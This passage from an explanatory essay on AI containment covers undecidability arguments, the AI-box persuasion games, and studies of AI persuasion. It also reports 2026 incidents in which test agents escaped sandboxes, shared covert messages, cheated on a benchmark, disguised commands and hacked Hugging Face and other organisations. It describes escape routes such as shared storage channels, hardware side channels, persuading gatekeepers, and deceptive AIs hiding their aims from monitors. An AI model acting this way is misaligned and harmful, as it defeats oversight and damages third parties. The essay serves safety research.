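Even if Yampolskiy's 91% estimate were correct, it would not make the theorem apply, because the two use "arbitrary" differently. The theorem means that a checker must handle every possible program, while Yampolskiy means that the developers did not design the AI for safety. A carelessly built AI is still one particular program, and its keepers might prove that it is safe or, if they can't, refuse to release it. They can also design the box carefully even if the AI's developers were careless.

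Russell's own qualification gives Yampolskiy a better argument. Russell was also pessimistic about methods that guarantee people won't understand the resulting AI, such as copying a human brain electronically or simulating evolution. If developers build the first general AI this way, they will lack the understanding that Russell's reply relies on. That is a reason to expect difficulty, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

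### Philosophical uses of the proof

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider combines the theorem with several other limits to argue that the containment problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". One is Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own soundness. Haider imagines an AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. It has to design a more powerful successor but can't prove that the successor will be reliable.

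Haider's argument depends heavily on a definition of complete control that requires people to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Nobody is likely to achieve that for a superintelligence. But Haider extends the argument to containment by claiming that an effective strategy would have to simulate the AI's behaviour in all possible scenarios. A checker that predicts harm might have to do this, but confining an AI to a locked room does not require it. The Deep Thought example is similarly about whether an AI can trust its successor, which matters most if people plan to release that successor.

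Haider still proposes "realistic non-perfect containment mechanisms", with monitoring and human oversight to catch harmful behaviour early, and accepts that these will have a small error rate.

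## Could the people guarding the box be talked into opening it?

A proof about the software around an AI doesn't rule out the AI convincing the employee at the terminal that she should release it. Evidence about this risk comes from a game played since 2002, in which one person pretends to be a boxed AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, and from more recent studies of how well real AI systems change people's minds compared with human persuaders.

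### The AI-box experiments

The game grew out of an argument with people who told Yudkowsky they would build an AI and keep it in a box until it convinced them it was friendly. He replied that it could manipulate the people around it no matter how good the physical security was. They answered that they could not imagine anything it could say that would change their minds. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a mailing list message, that the point of the experiment was to show they were wrong.

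Two people talk by text for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to release the AI, so tricking someone into typing the words by accident doesn't count. Datawitch summarises the other rules in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The AI player may lie but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may be as stubborn or irrational as he likes and may step out of character.

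Yudkowsky played the AI five times. He describes the first two games, both in 2002, on his website. He promised Nathan Russell $10 and David McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box, and both let him out. Three more people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. As he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first of these games and lost the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

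He has kept the transcripts secret. In a second message to the mailing list, he explained that he did not want readers to say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeepers, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them.

Other people have had mixed results. According to Bloom and Multicore's encyclopedia entry *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played 26 games and talked his way out of many but not all of them. He approached his gatekeepers and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him.

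By late September 2013, a forum user called Tuxedage had played the AI four times and won once. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that win, against a player called SoundLogic, and a game he won as gatekeeper by keeping the AI in. He thought that gatekeepers should win by default. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, he described two of his three losses and concluded, "I'm not sure what this proves."

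The AI player won in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015) and gave up in *Gatekeeper Victory: AI Box Reflection* (2022). Datawitch, as gatekeeper, released the AI player, a housemate called Ra, after about four hours. That makes 13 games and six releases, excluding Corwin's games and one further win that Tuxedage counted in his record but did not describe in these posts.

The gatekeepers' accounts are more informative than the score. Datawitch had thought only a superintelligence could win. Of the two gatekeepers whose losses Tuxedage described in his update, one had given him a 2% chance beforehand and the other less than 1%. Afterwards, they put his chances against the average person at 80% and 90%. SoundLogic, who had let him out, later decided that this had been a mistake, but in a real laboratory that realization might come too late.

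### What the games are worth as evidence

Yudkowsky's five games are too few to give a useful success rate. Three wins would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, but they were volunteers who found the question interesting.

People may also be more likely to write about a surprising defeat than an easy win. One reader of Datawitch's account had won as a gatekeeper without reporting it and wondered how many others had done the same.

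Secrecy makes the wins hard to interpret. A gatekeeper might release the AI to make people take the danger more seriously, or accept a bribe that the rules forbid. Another of Datawitch's readers suggested that a trusted third party read each transcript and report only whether anything like this had happened. Someone read the transcript of Tuxedage's win and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but this didn't check the gatekeeper's private motives.

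Most of the gatekeepers also had little to lose. Datawitch played for no money and thought the official $20 wouldn't matter to a well-paid software engineer. Yudkowsky won both of his games for small sums but only one of the three for large sums. This fits the idea that people resist harder when giving in would lose them more money, but five games are too few to establish it.

A real gatekeeper would have far more at stake than someone playing a game, but it is unclear whether that would make her harder or easier to persuade. In *AI box role plays*, a forum discussion, one participant argues that someone trying not to destroy the world should be harder to persuade than a player. Another replies that a player who wants to win can ignore anything that happens in the story, while a real gatekeeper would open the box if she came to believe the consequences would be better. Both could be right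 about different people. For example, an employee who believes the AI can cure her child's disease has a reason to release it that no player has.

Datawitch replies to these criticisms that even one human success makes the point. The human player had ordinary intelligence, only a few hours, and no way out except the gatekeeper's consent. A win under those handicaps is at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could win too.

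This is a good answer to people who say that no words could ever persuade them, because one counterexample refutes a claim that strong. It doesn't show how often persuasion would work on a trained employee, which a laboratory needs to know. If each conversation independently had just a 1% chance of succeeding, the AI would have about a 50% chance of getting out within 69 conversations.

### How persuasive AI systems are

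Researchers can now test persuasion with a real AI instead of a human playing one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders so far. They ran four experiments, registered in advance, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

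The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

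The table gives each group's average effect, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A laboratory could impose the same limits on a boxed AI, but its staff would still face a persuader as good as some of the best humans.

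Earlier studies gave more varied results. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with people who had an incentive to succeed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at leading people to both correct and false answers, according to a summary in *Import AI 414* by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews studies in which AI was more persuasive than humans and others in which it was less persuasive, and context explained much of the difference.

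### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

Shifting someone's view by 13 points on a scale is very different from persuading an employee to open the box. The participants lost nothing by changing their minds, and nobody had told them not to. The employee would be breaking a rule and could lose her job, and she can take a day to decide or ask a colleague.

Some experiments have measured actions as well as opinions. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied 2,012 people choosing one of five books. When an AI promoted a sponsored book, 61% picked it, compared with 22% of those using a search page. Choosing at random would have given 20%.

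*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers two experiments with 14,779 people. AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour. Supplying information helped to change attitudes but showed no such benefit for actions. So an AI's success at changing opinions is a poor guide to what it could get people to do.

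All of these actions took little effort and were permitted. None of the studies asked a trained person to break a rule she had agreed to keep. The closest everyday comparison came from one of Datawitch's readers, who pointed out that prisoners try to talk their way past guards all the time and almost always fail. Another reader replied with examples of real escapes, including two patients who got away from their escorts in a hospital, but did not indicate that persuasion played a part in any of them.

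The prison comparison suggests that rules and training work well against people of ordinary ability. A superintelligence would presumably be much more persuasive, and it might have months with the same employee instead of 14 minutes. Current experiments can't show how much difference that would make, but they show that text can be more persuasive than what expert humans write.

### More than one gatekeeper

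The obvious remedy is to require several people to agree before anyone opens the box. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one gatekeeper, independently of the others. If three gatekeepers must all agree, its chance of getting out is 0.1%. If any one of the three can open the box alone, its chance rises to 27%, so adding gatekeepers makes the box less secure unless they need one another's consent to open it.

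People disagree about whether several gatekeepers would judge an AI's arguments independently. Supporters of using more than one think that a group of people who are suspicious of one another is much harder to persuade than one person. Critics answer that an argument that persuades the first gatekeeper may well persuade the second, and that the first may then help persuade the second. They think a few more humans make little difference to a mind that understands humans thoroughly.

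The laboratory could also have one employee read the AI's answers and give the keys only to others who never see them. The AI could then influence the key holders only through her. This is safer, but the key holders would know the AI only from her reports, so they would find it harder to recognise one that deserved to be released.

A laboratory that never intends to release its AI doesn't need to give anyone a way to let it out. Yudkowsky's game was aimed at people who planned to open the box once the AI had convinced them, which requires gatekeepers who are open to persuasion. Without such a plan, the AI would have to talk someone into sabotage, such as plugging in a forbidden cable, and the game doesn't test that.

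### Saying less, or nothing

An AI can't persuade anyone if nobody reads its output, but then nobody learns anything from it either, which is why Chalmers called a fully sealed system pointless. Most proposals therefore allow some output but try to restrict it.

In the narrowest version, the terminal displays only "yes" or "no", always after the same delay so that the timing carries no information. Each answer then carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so a thousand answers could spell out at most 125 characters at eight bits each, or about 20 words. Allowing "don't know" as a third answer would raise the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per answer.

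The AI would find it hard to use even this much for a message of its own. If it answers every question truthfully, it has no choice about what to send. To spell out a message, it has to give some wrong answers, and the employee may catch it if she already knows some of the right ones. It can choose its answers freely only on questions she can't check.

The limit restricts what the AI can say, but not what people do because they trust it. Suppose the laboratory has a list of about a million molecules and wants to know which would make the best drug. The employee can find it with 20 questions by asking whether it is in the first half of the list, then repeating the question for the half that remains. The AI has sent only 20 bits, but it has chosen a substance that a company may manufacture and doctors may give to millions of patients. If one molecule on the list is a slow poison, the AI could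 choose that one. People who had received 980 correct answers before these 20 might not test it very carefully.

The damage a short answer can do therefore depends on the worst option people are prepared to act on. The laboratory could remove the dangerous molecules from the list first, but it would have to test all million to find them, which is the work it wanted the AI to save. It would do better to test only the molecule the AI picks, as thoroughly as it would test one from an untrusted source.

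That works when an answer is easier to check than to find. With mathematics, the laboratory could let the AI write a long proof, have a simple program check it, and show the employee only whether it is valid, so that she would be trusting the program rather than the AI. But no such check exists for a question like "Will this economic policy prevent a war?", and if the AI had a long record of being right, its "yes" alone could persuade a government.

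## What containment of real AI systems has shown

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented escape of real AI systems so far, and it involved no persuasion. The agents were far less capable than a superintelligence, and their sandboxes were much less restrictive than a locked room with one terminal.

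### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent had its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. But the agents needed to install software packages, so the sandboxes could reach a shared package store inside the company. OpenAI had also turned off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

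METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two investigators to OpenAI, along with one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in the package store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

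The store was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. His weaker rule would have let the agents use it only if it was trustworthy or also confined. It was neither, because it had a route to the internet and flaws nobody knew about.

The number of agents also mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a hole by itself, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents would find one would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Once the agents could share what they learned, all of them could use a hole that one had found.

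METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scoring program would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were looking for solutions online.

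On either account, the incident resembles the story that Babcock and his co-authors told in 2016 about an AI that breaks out of *Super Mario Brothers* to raise its score. The agents did not need to want freedom. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's trials, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The longer history comes from OpenAI's report, which METR did not check.

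| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message in the package store | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team saw some of this activity, but it continued |
| 27 June | Explored the internal network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could go on |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store, which they already controlled | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
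| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's research computers | Staff investigated an alert, connected the agents with Hugging Face on 20 July and stopped the tests |

OpenAI stopped the tests 55 days after agents first reached the internet through the store. Its repairs in early July kept the agents off the internet for about a day after testing resumed. Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know at the time that its own agents were responsible.

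The slow response probably made the later escape more likely. The research model that did most of the damage was being trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that this happened more often as one of the training runs went on. Training an AI in a leaky box can therefore teach it to look for leaks, which can raise the risk of escape over time.

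### What the break-in cost

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, took credentials for several of its internal systems and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service of another company, Modal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

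Most of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but it could not make the copied files secret again. OpenAI could still switch off the agents because the models ran on its own computers. By 23 July, it had shut down all known work involving the research model's family. Six days later, it found another version of the model and shut that down too.

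OpenAI then removed the package store from these sandboxes and extended its monitoring of the reasoning models write out as they work. Under the new rules, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), an automated monitor should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made the estimate knowing what to look for.

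The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring system requires about a fifth more computing for the work it covers. This is well within what Babcock and colleagues thought laboratories would accept once they knew they were close to human-level AI.

### The September escape and other incidents

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model reached the live internet on 20 September, two months after the break-in. The agent was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web during a training run, but it found a gap in the filtering and used a public chatbot.

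OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the training was safe. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. The known harm was slight, but the incident showed that the containment was still flawed after it had been repaired.

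OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

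Some of the year's incidents involved agents that already had internet access and went beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found keys for obtaining data from the US Department of Education, and others that copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Neither case appears to have exposed private information. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, though the agents had no clear instructions on how they could use the internet.

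OpenAI has published the most about its failures, but other laboratories have had them too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during tests. According to a Constellation Research headline, Anthropic said Claude had hacked three companies.

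Nobody knows how complete this record is. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that agents turned a public wiki page into a message board and that OpenAI disclosed the incident only weeks later. Laboratories also have little reason to announce that a sandbox held. The published cases therefore show that escapes happen but not how often, and Yampolskiy's list of broken locks and vaults has the same limitation.

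### Two readings of the same failures

One interpretation of the events of 2026 is that boxes already fail against systems far short of superintelligence. Although OpenAI is rich and has a professional security team, the agents were back on the internet about a day after it resumed testing with a repaired store. If these agents could do that, a superintelligence should find it easy. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

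The other reading is that the boxes were weak. OpenAI had put agents skilled at hacking in sandboxes with a shared service, switched off some of their safeguards and given them tasks they could not solve honestly. Woodward, one of the experts Scientific American consulted, said that the agents had invented no wholly new hacking method and that letting them get so far was "probably slightly reckless". On this view, the laboratories survived the failures and learned from them.

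It is easier to call a box weak after it has failed, and OpenAI, whose report still describes the July environment as secure, presumably believed that it was at the time. The sandbox may have seemed stronger than it was because earlier models had not tried very hard to leave. OpenAI writes that another persistent model often kept trying when it reached the limits of a sandbox, whereas its predecessors would stop and return to the user. Years of experience with the earlier models would have been little evidence of whether the sandbox could withstand the new one.

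The second reading is right about which boxes failed. They had openings that made the AI more useful or easier to train, and none was a system with no network and a single terminal. OpenAI has since closed some of those openings, with tolerable drawbacks. The incidents are good evidence that laboratories were not containing their agents adequately in 2026, but weaker evidence about how well the best box they could have built would have worked.

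These failures also don't support the claim that no box can hold a dangerous AI for a useful time. OpenAI kept learning from its models between the failures, and the damage was limited, though partly because the agents were trying to pass a test rather than stay free. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scoring program. An AI that wanted to remain at large would have reason to hide its activity from its operators and copy itself somewhere they couldn't switch it off.

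### Does stronger AI help the keeper or the kept?

Better models can also improve containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its new containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones), new routes to the internet, and ways for isolated tasks to communicate. The same kinds of weakness had mattered in July, but this time OpenAI was deliberately looking for them.

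Developers have several advantages when containing an AI. They can give testers the complete plans of the box, let them attack it without a time limit, and repair the flaws found before putting anything dangerous inside. Developers can also remove any part that is hard to defend. OpenAI could take the package store away, whereas Mozilla had to keep Firefox working for its users while it fixed hundreds of flaws.

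But the AI in the box may be better at finding flaws than any AI the keeper can trust. Laboratories expect each new model to be more capable than the last, so a tester from the previous generation may miss flaws that the new model would find. In July, the unreleased research model did most of the damage, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

The gap may also widen. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last.

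AI also helps people detect and investigate an escape. Hugging Face's first warning came from a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours rather than the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use a model with downloadable weights instead. OpenAI's agents had been running with reduced safeguards, so in this case safeguards hindered the defender more than the attacker.

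Monitoring depends on the AI leaving a readable trace. The July agents wrote openly about cheating, so they would have been easy to catch if anyone had been reading. They had also begun to tamper with the evidence. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised which command it was running, though these were small and obvious trials. *Fortune* notes that, according to research from Anthropic and others, a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe its aims. A more capable AI could hide its aims better, so the July agents are probably an easy case for this kind of monitoring.

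### Proving that software is secure

Finding and fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none remain, but a machine-checked proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Someone first writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do, and then writes a proof that the program always meets it. The proof is in a language strict enough for another program to check every step. The theorem about arbitrary programs doesn't prevent this, because each proof concerns one particular program.

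Such proofs can take years. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. The proof showed that the whole core behaves as its specification requires.

A box can be much smaller than an operating system, though, and if AI models can write the proofs easily, it may become practical to prove a lot about the box.

Proofs also reduce the need to trust the AI that helps. A superintelligence inspecting its own box could leave a flaw unreported, but it can't produce a valid proof that the box has no flaws of a certain kind if one exists. The keeper has to trust only the specification and the checker, which can be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. This is the best reason so far to think that stronger AI could help the keeper even when the strongest AI is the one in the box.

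A proof about software assumes that the hardware works as its designers intended. A chip may have a fault, and even a perfect chip uses more power when it works harder. A program on an isolated computer could be provably free of memory errors and still send signals by varying its workload to change the speed of the cooling fan.

A proof also cannot control what people do. A gatekeeper who decides to open the box would be using its software exactly as the specification allows. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June had already found that the agents were using the package store as a message board, and advised that the test did not have to stop.

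People can also prove a property that isn't enough to contain the system. OpenAI's sandboxes were meant to have no direct connection to the internet, and a proof that they had none would have been correct throughout the July break-in. The agents reached the internet through the package store, which they had permission to use.

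## Would the time gained be worth having?

Suppose a laboratory removes the package store and every other opening it can find, and its box then holds a dangerous AI for a year. People who agree that the box will eventually fail still disagree about what that year is worth. In *Don't Build Gods*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy explains why he thinks measures like boxing "only buy time". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, wants to gain as much time as possible. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society "more time to prepare".

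Whether any box can hold for a useful time depends on what the delay is for.

### Four uses for a delay

One use of the time is to study the AI. Researchers need to test it and look inside it, but little besides their own notes has to leave the box. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months of this would be enough to solve alignment. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said it would probably take more than a year, because developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and perhaps restart training with a different design. If humans did all the research themselves, he thought even a decade would probably be too short.

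Another use is to have the AI do the safety research. This needs a much wider channel than "yes" or "no", since the AI has to send out long technical documents that people then act on. Kokotajlo thinks a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years, provided they are themselves aligned and not deceiving anyone.

A laboratory could also use the time to prepare defences, for example by having the AI find flaws in other people's software for them to fix. A lead of weeks or months may be enough for one product, if the fixes reach users before attackers have an equally capable AI. But publishing a fix can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that the AI model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes.

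Finally, governments could use the time to agree on a halt. The box can then stay almost closed, because only evidence that persuades them of the danger has to come out. Inspectors would need technology for checking what other countries' data centres are doing. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander expects this technology to take one to two years to get ready. Negotiations could take longer. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, the researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher think building an off switch and then halting is the best strategy, and it depends on fewer conditions than the alternatives they considered.

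Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a halt that lasts for decades. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the book's website, they propose using the time to make human researchers much more intelligent through biotechnology. They accept that a ban can't last forever either. They therefore disagree with the optimists partly about how much time is needed, since a box that holds for a year would be of little use for a plan that takes decades.

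### The optimists' case

The most detailed recent plan for using a delay is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo wrote with five colleagues. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence until 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says the two countries would stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, when it is about as capable as the best human minds. They would keep these AIs in guarded data centres and have them work on alignment. He allows about ten years for this, although superintelligence arrives sooner in the scenario.

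The keepers would search everyone who enters or leaves for storage devices, and have AIs from other companies and countries watch the ones in the box. They would also make the outgoing connections so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. Alexander says none of this would control a true superintelligence, which is why nobody in the scenario builds one yet. The plan relies on the same idea as Turchin's safe operating level, a level at which an AI is useful but cannot break out of its box.

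A slow connection can keep an AI in and still let a great deal of research out. Suppose a model takes up 10 terabytes, or 8 × 10¹³ bits, and the connection carries 100,000 bits a second. Copying the model would take 8 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 25 years. But the same connection could carry about 180 million words of text a day, enough for 1,800 people each reading 100,000 words. The limit on useful work would be how much people could read and check.

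In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, estimated a 7% risk of AI takeover if strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. His estimates fall between these figures for a plan in which the US government secures one to three years and for one in which a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't isolate the effect of time, because a world that can arrange a ten-year delay would also be more careful in other ways. Kokotajlo is less hopeful and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under the ten-year plan.

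A company with a lead of only a few months has to decide when to use it. Greenblatt and his co-author Thomas Larsen have drafted a roadmap for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, another writer's summary, explains that their default advice is to keep improving the AI until it is just capable enough to take over safety research, and then pause. A month of delay is more useful at that point because the AI can do more of the work. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls this "burning the lead" and considers it dangerous, but says it is hard to think of anything better if nobody can arrange a global pause. Greenblatt and Larsen say that a takeover by a misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan.

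### Good behaviour inside the box

An AI that wants to leave has a reason to behave well until its operators release it. A misaligned AI that understands its situation could work out that its operators would retrain it if they knew its aims, and hide those aims until it no longer needed to. Kokotajlo calls such problems hidden failures because they become obvious only when it is too late to correct them.

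How much a test is worth depends on whether a deceptive AI would fail it. Suppose the staff think there is a 20% chance that their AI wants to escape. An AI that doesn't want to escape always passes their test, and a careless one that does passes 10% of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it wants to escape falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If the AI can recognise the test, and would pass 95% of the time even if it wanted to escape, the same calculation gives about 19%, so the staff have learned almost nothing. Another eleven months of similar tests would not help much, because an AI that recognised one would probably recognise the rest.

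Yudkowsky and Soares think ordinary research methods will fail because observing a weaker AI in a box would not show how a stronger one would behave once it could safely stop pretending. Scientists usually learn by trial and error, but people would have to get the step from human-level AI to superintelligence right on the first try.

Optimists reply that a delay gives researchers time to make better tests. In Alexander's account of the plan, researchers would deliberately create misaligned AIs under extreme security and watch what the AIs do. If the tests caught only half of them, the researchers would know not to rely on the tests. This is a worthwhile use of a year of containment, though an AI trained to deceive might be easier to catch than one that learned deception without anyone noticing. The method also works best on AIs that still make mistakes, as the agents that broke into Hugging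 Face did.

### Research that people have to check

Research by a boxed AI creates a similar problem, since a misaligned AI could hand over a flawed alignment method. If people can't check the work, they have to trust the AI, even though the work was supposed to make that trust possible. Alexander calls this a "bootstraps problem".

Checking also limits how much research fits into a short delay. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that beyond a certain level a more capable AI would produce no more usable research, because its keepers would have to hold it back until they understood what it had done. Suppose the AI does four fifths of a project ten times as fast as people could, and people do the remaining fifth, the checking, at normal speed. The project takes

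0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28

of the usual time, so a three-month delay yields about 11 months of ordinary research. An infinitely fast AI would raise this to only 15 months. That might just satisfy Kokotajlo's "more than a year", but it is nowhere near a decade.

One answer is to have the AI start with work that people can check, and to use that work to make the AI more trustworthy before asking it for anything harder. The roadmap also suggests having AIs improve the technology for verifying international agreements. People can test much of that work by having one team build a device and another try to cheat it. A boxed AI might therefore be better at helping people gain time than at solving alignment.

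John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that this effort is directed at the wrong AI. He says intentional scheming by the first very useful AIs accounts for a relatively small share of the total risk, and research on containing those AIs is not meant to work on more powerful ones. Babcock and his co-authors could agree with the second point and still want a box, because they meant it as a place to develop better methods. But if the boxed AI's research is unreliable for reasons other than scheming, preventing every escape will not improve it.

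### The dam

Containment might also make people feel safer than they are. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argued this in March 2025 in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*. A comment below his post compares containment to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the kind that comes once in fifty years. People build houses near the river because it seems safe, so the big flood does more damage than it would have done without the dam.

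Kulveit's main concern is that boxing AIs would deprive society of warnings. He argues that society already has many ways to resist a takeover, so most of the AIs that a box would stop would have failed anyway. Their failures would have frightened people into taking the danger seriously. If a laboratory stops an AI instead, he expects the laboratory to announce vaguely that its safety systems worked, and the public to learn little. He exempts boxes based on formal methods or theory, which he thinks have a better chance of working on stronger AIs.

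One reply in the discussion is that the worst things a misaligned AI could do, such as sabotaging safety research or secretly running a copy of itself on the company's computers, would give the public no warning. The choice is therefore between a laboratory that catches them and one that doesn't. Another participant objected to the attitude behind the dam comparison, arguing that if a flood is about to destroy existing houses by a river, it seems wrong to refuse to protect them because more people might build there later.

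The events of 2026 partly support Kulveit. OpenAI tightened its rules after the public break-in at Hugging Face, not after the alert in June. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that within weeks of the break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The letter may have had other causes. But laboratories can publish accounts of escapes they prevented, and a rule requiring this would preserve some of the warning without the damage.

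### The climber and the chalk

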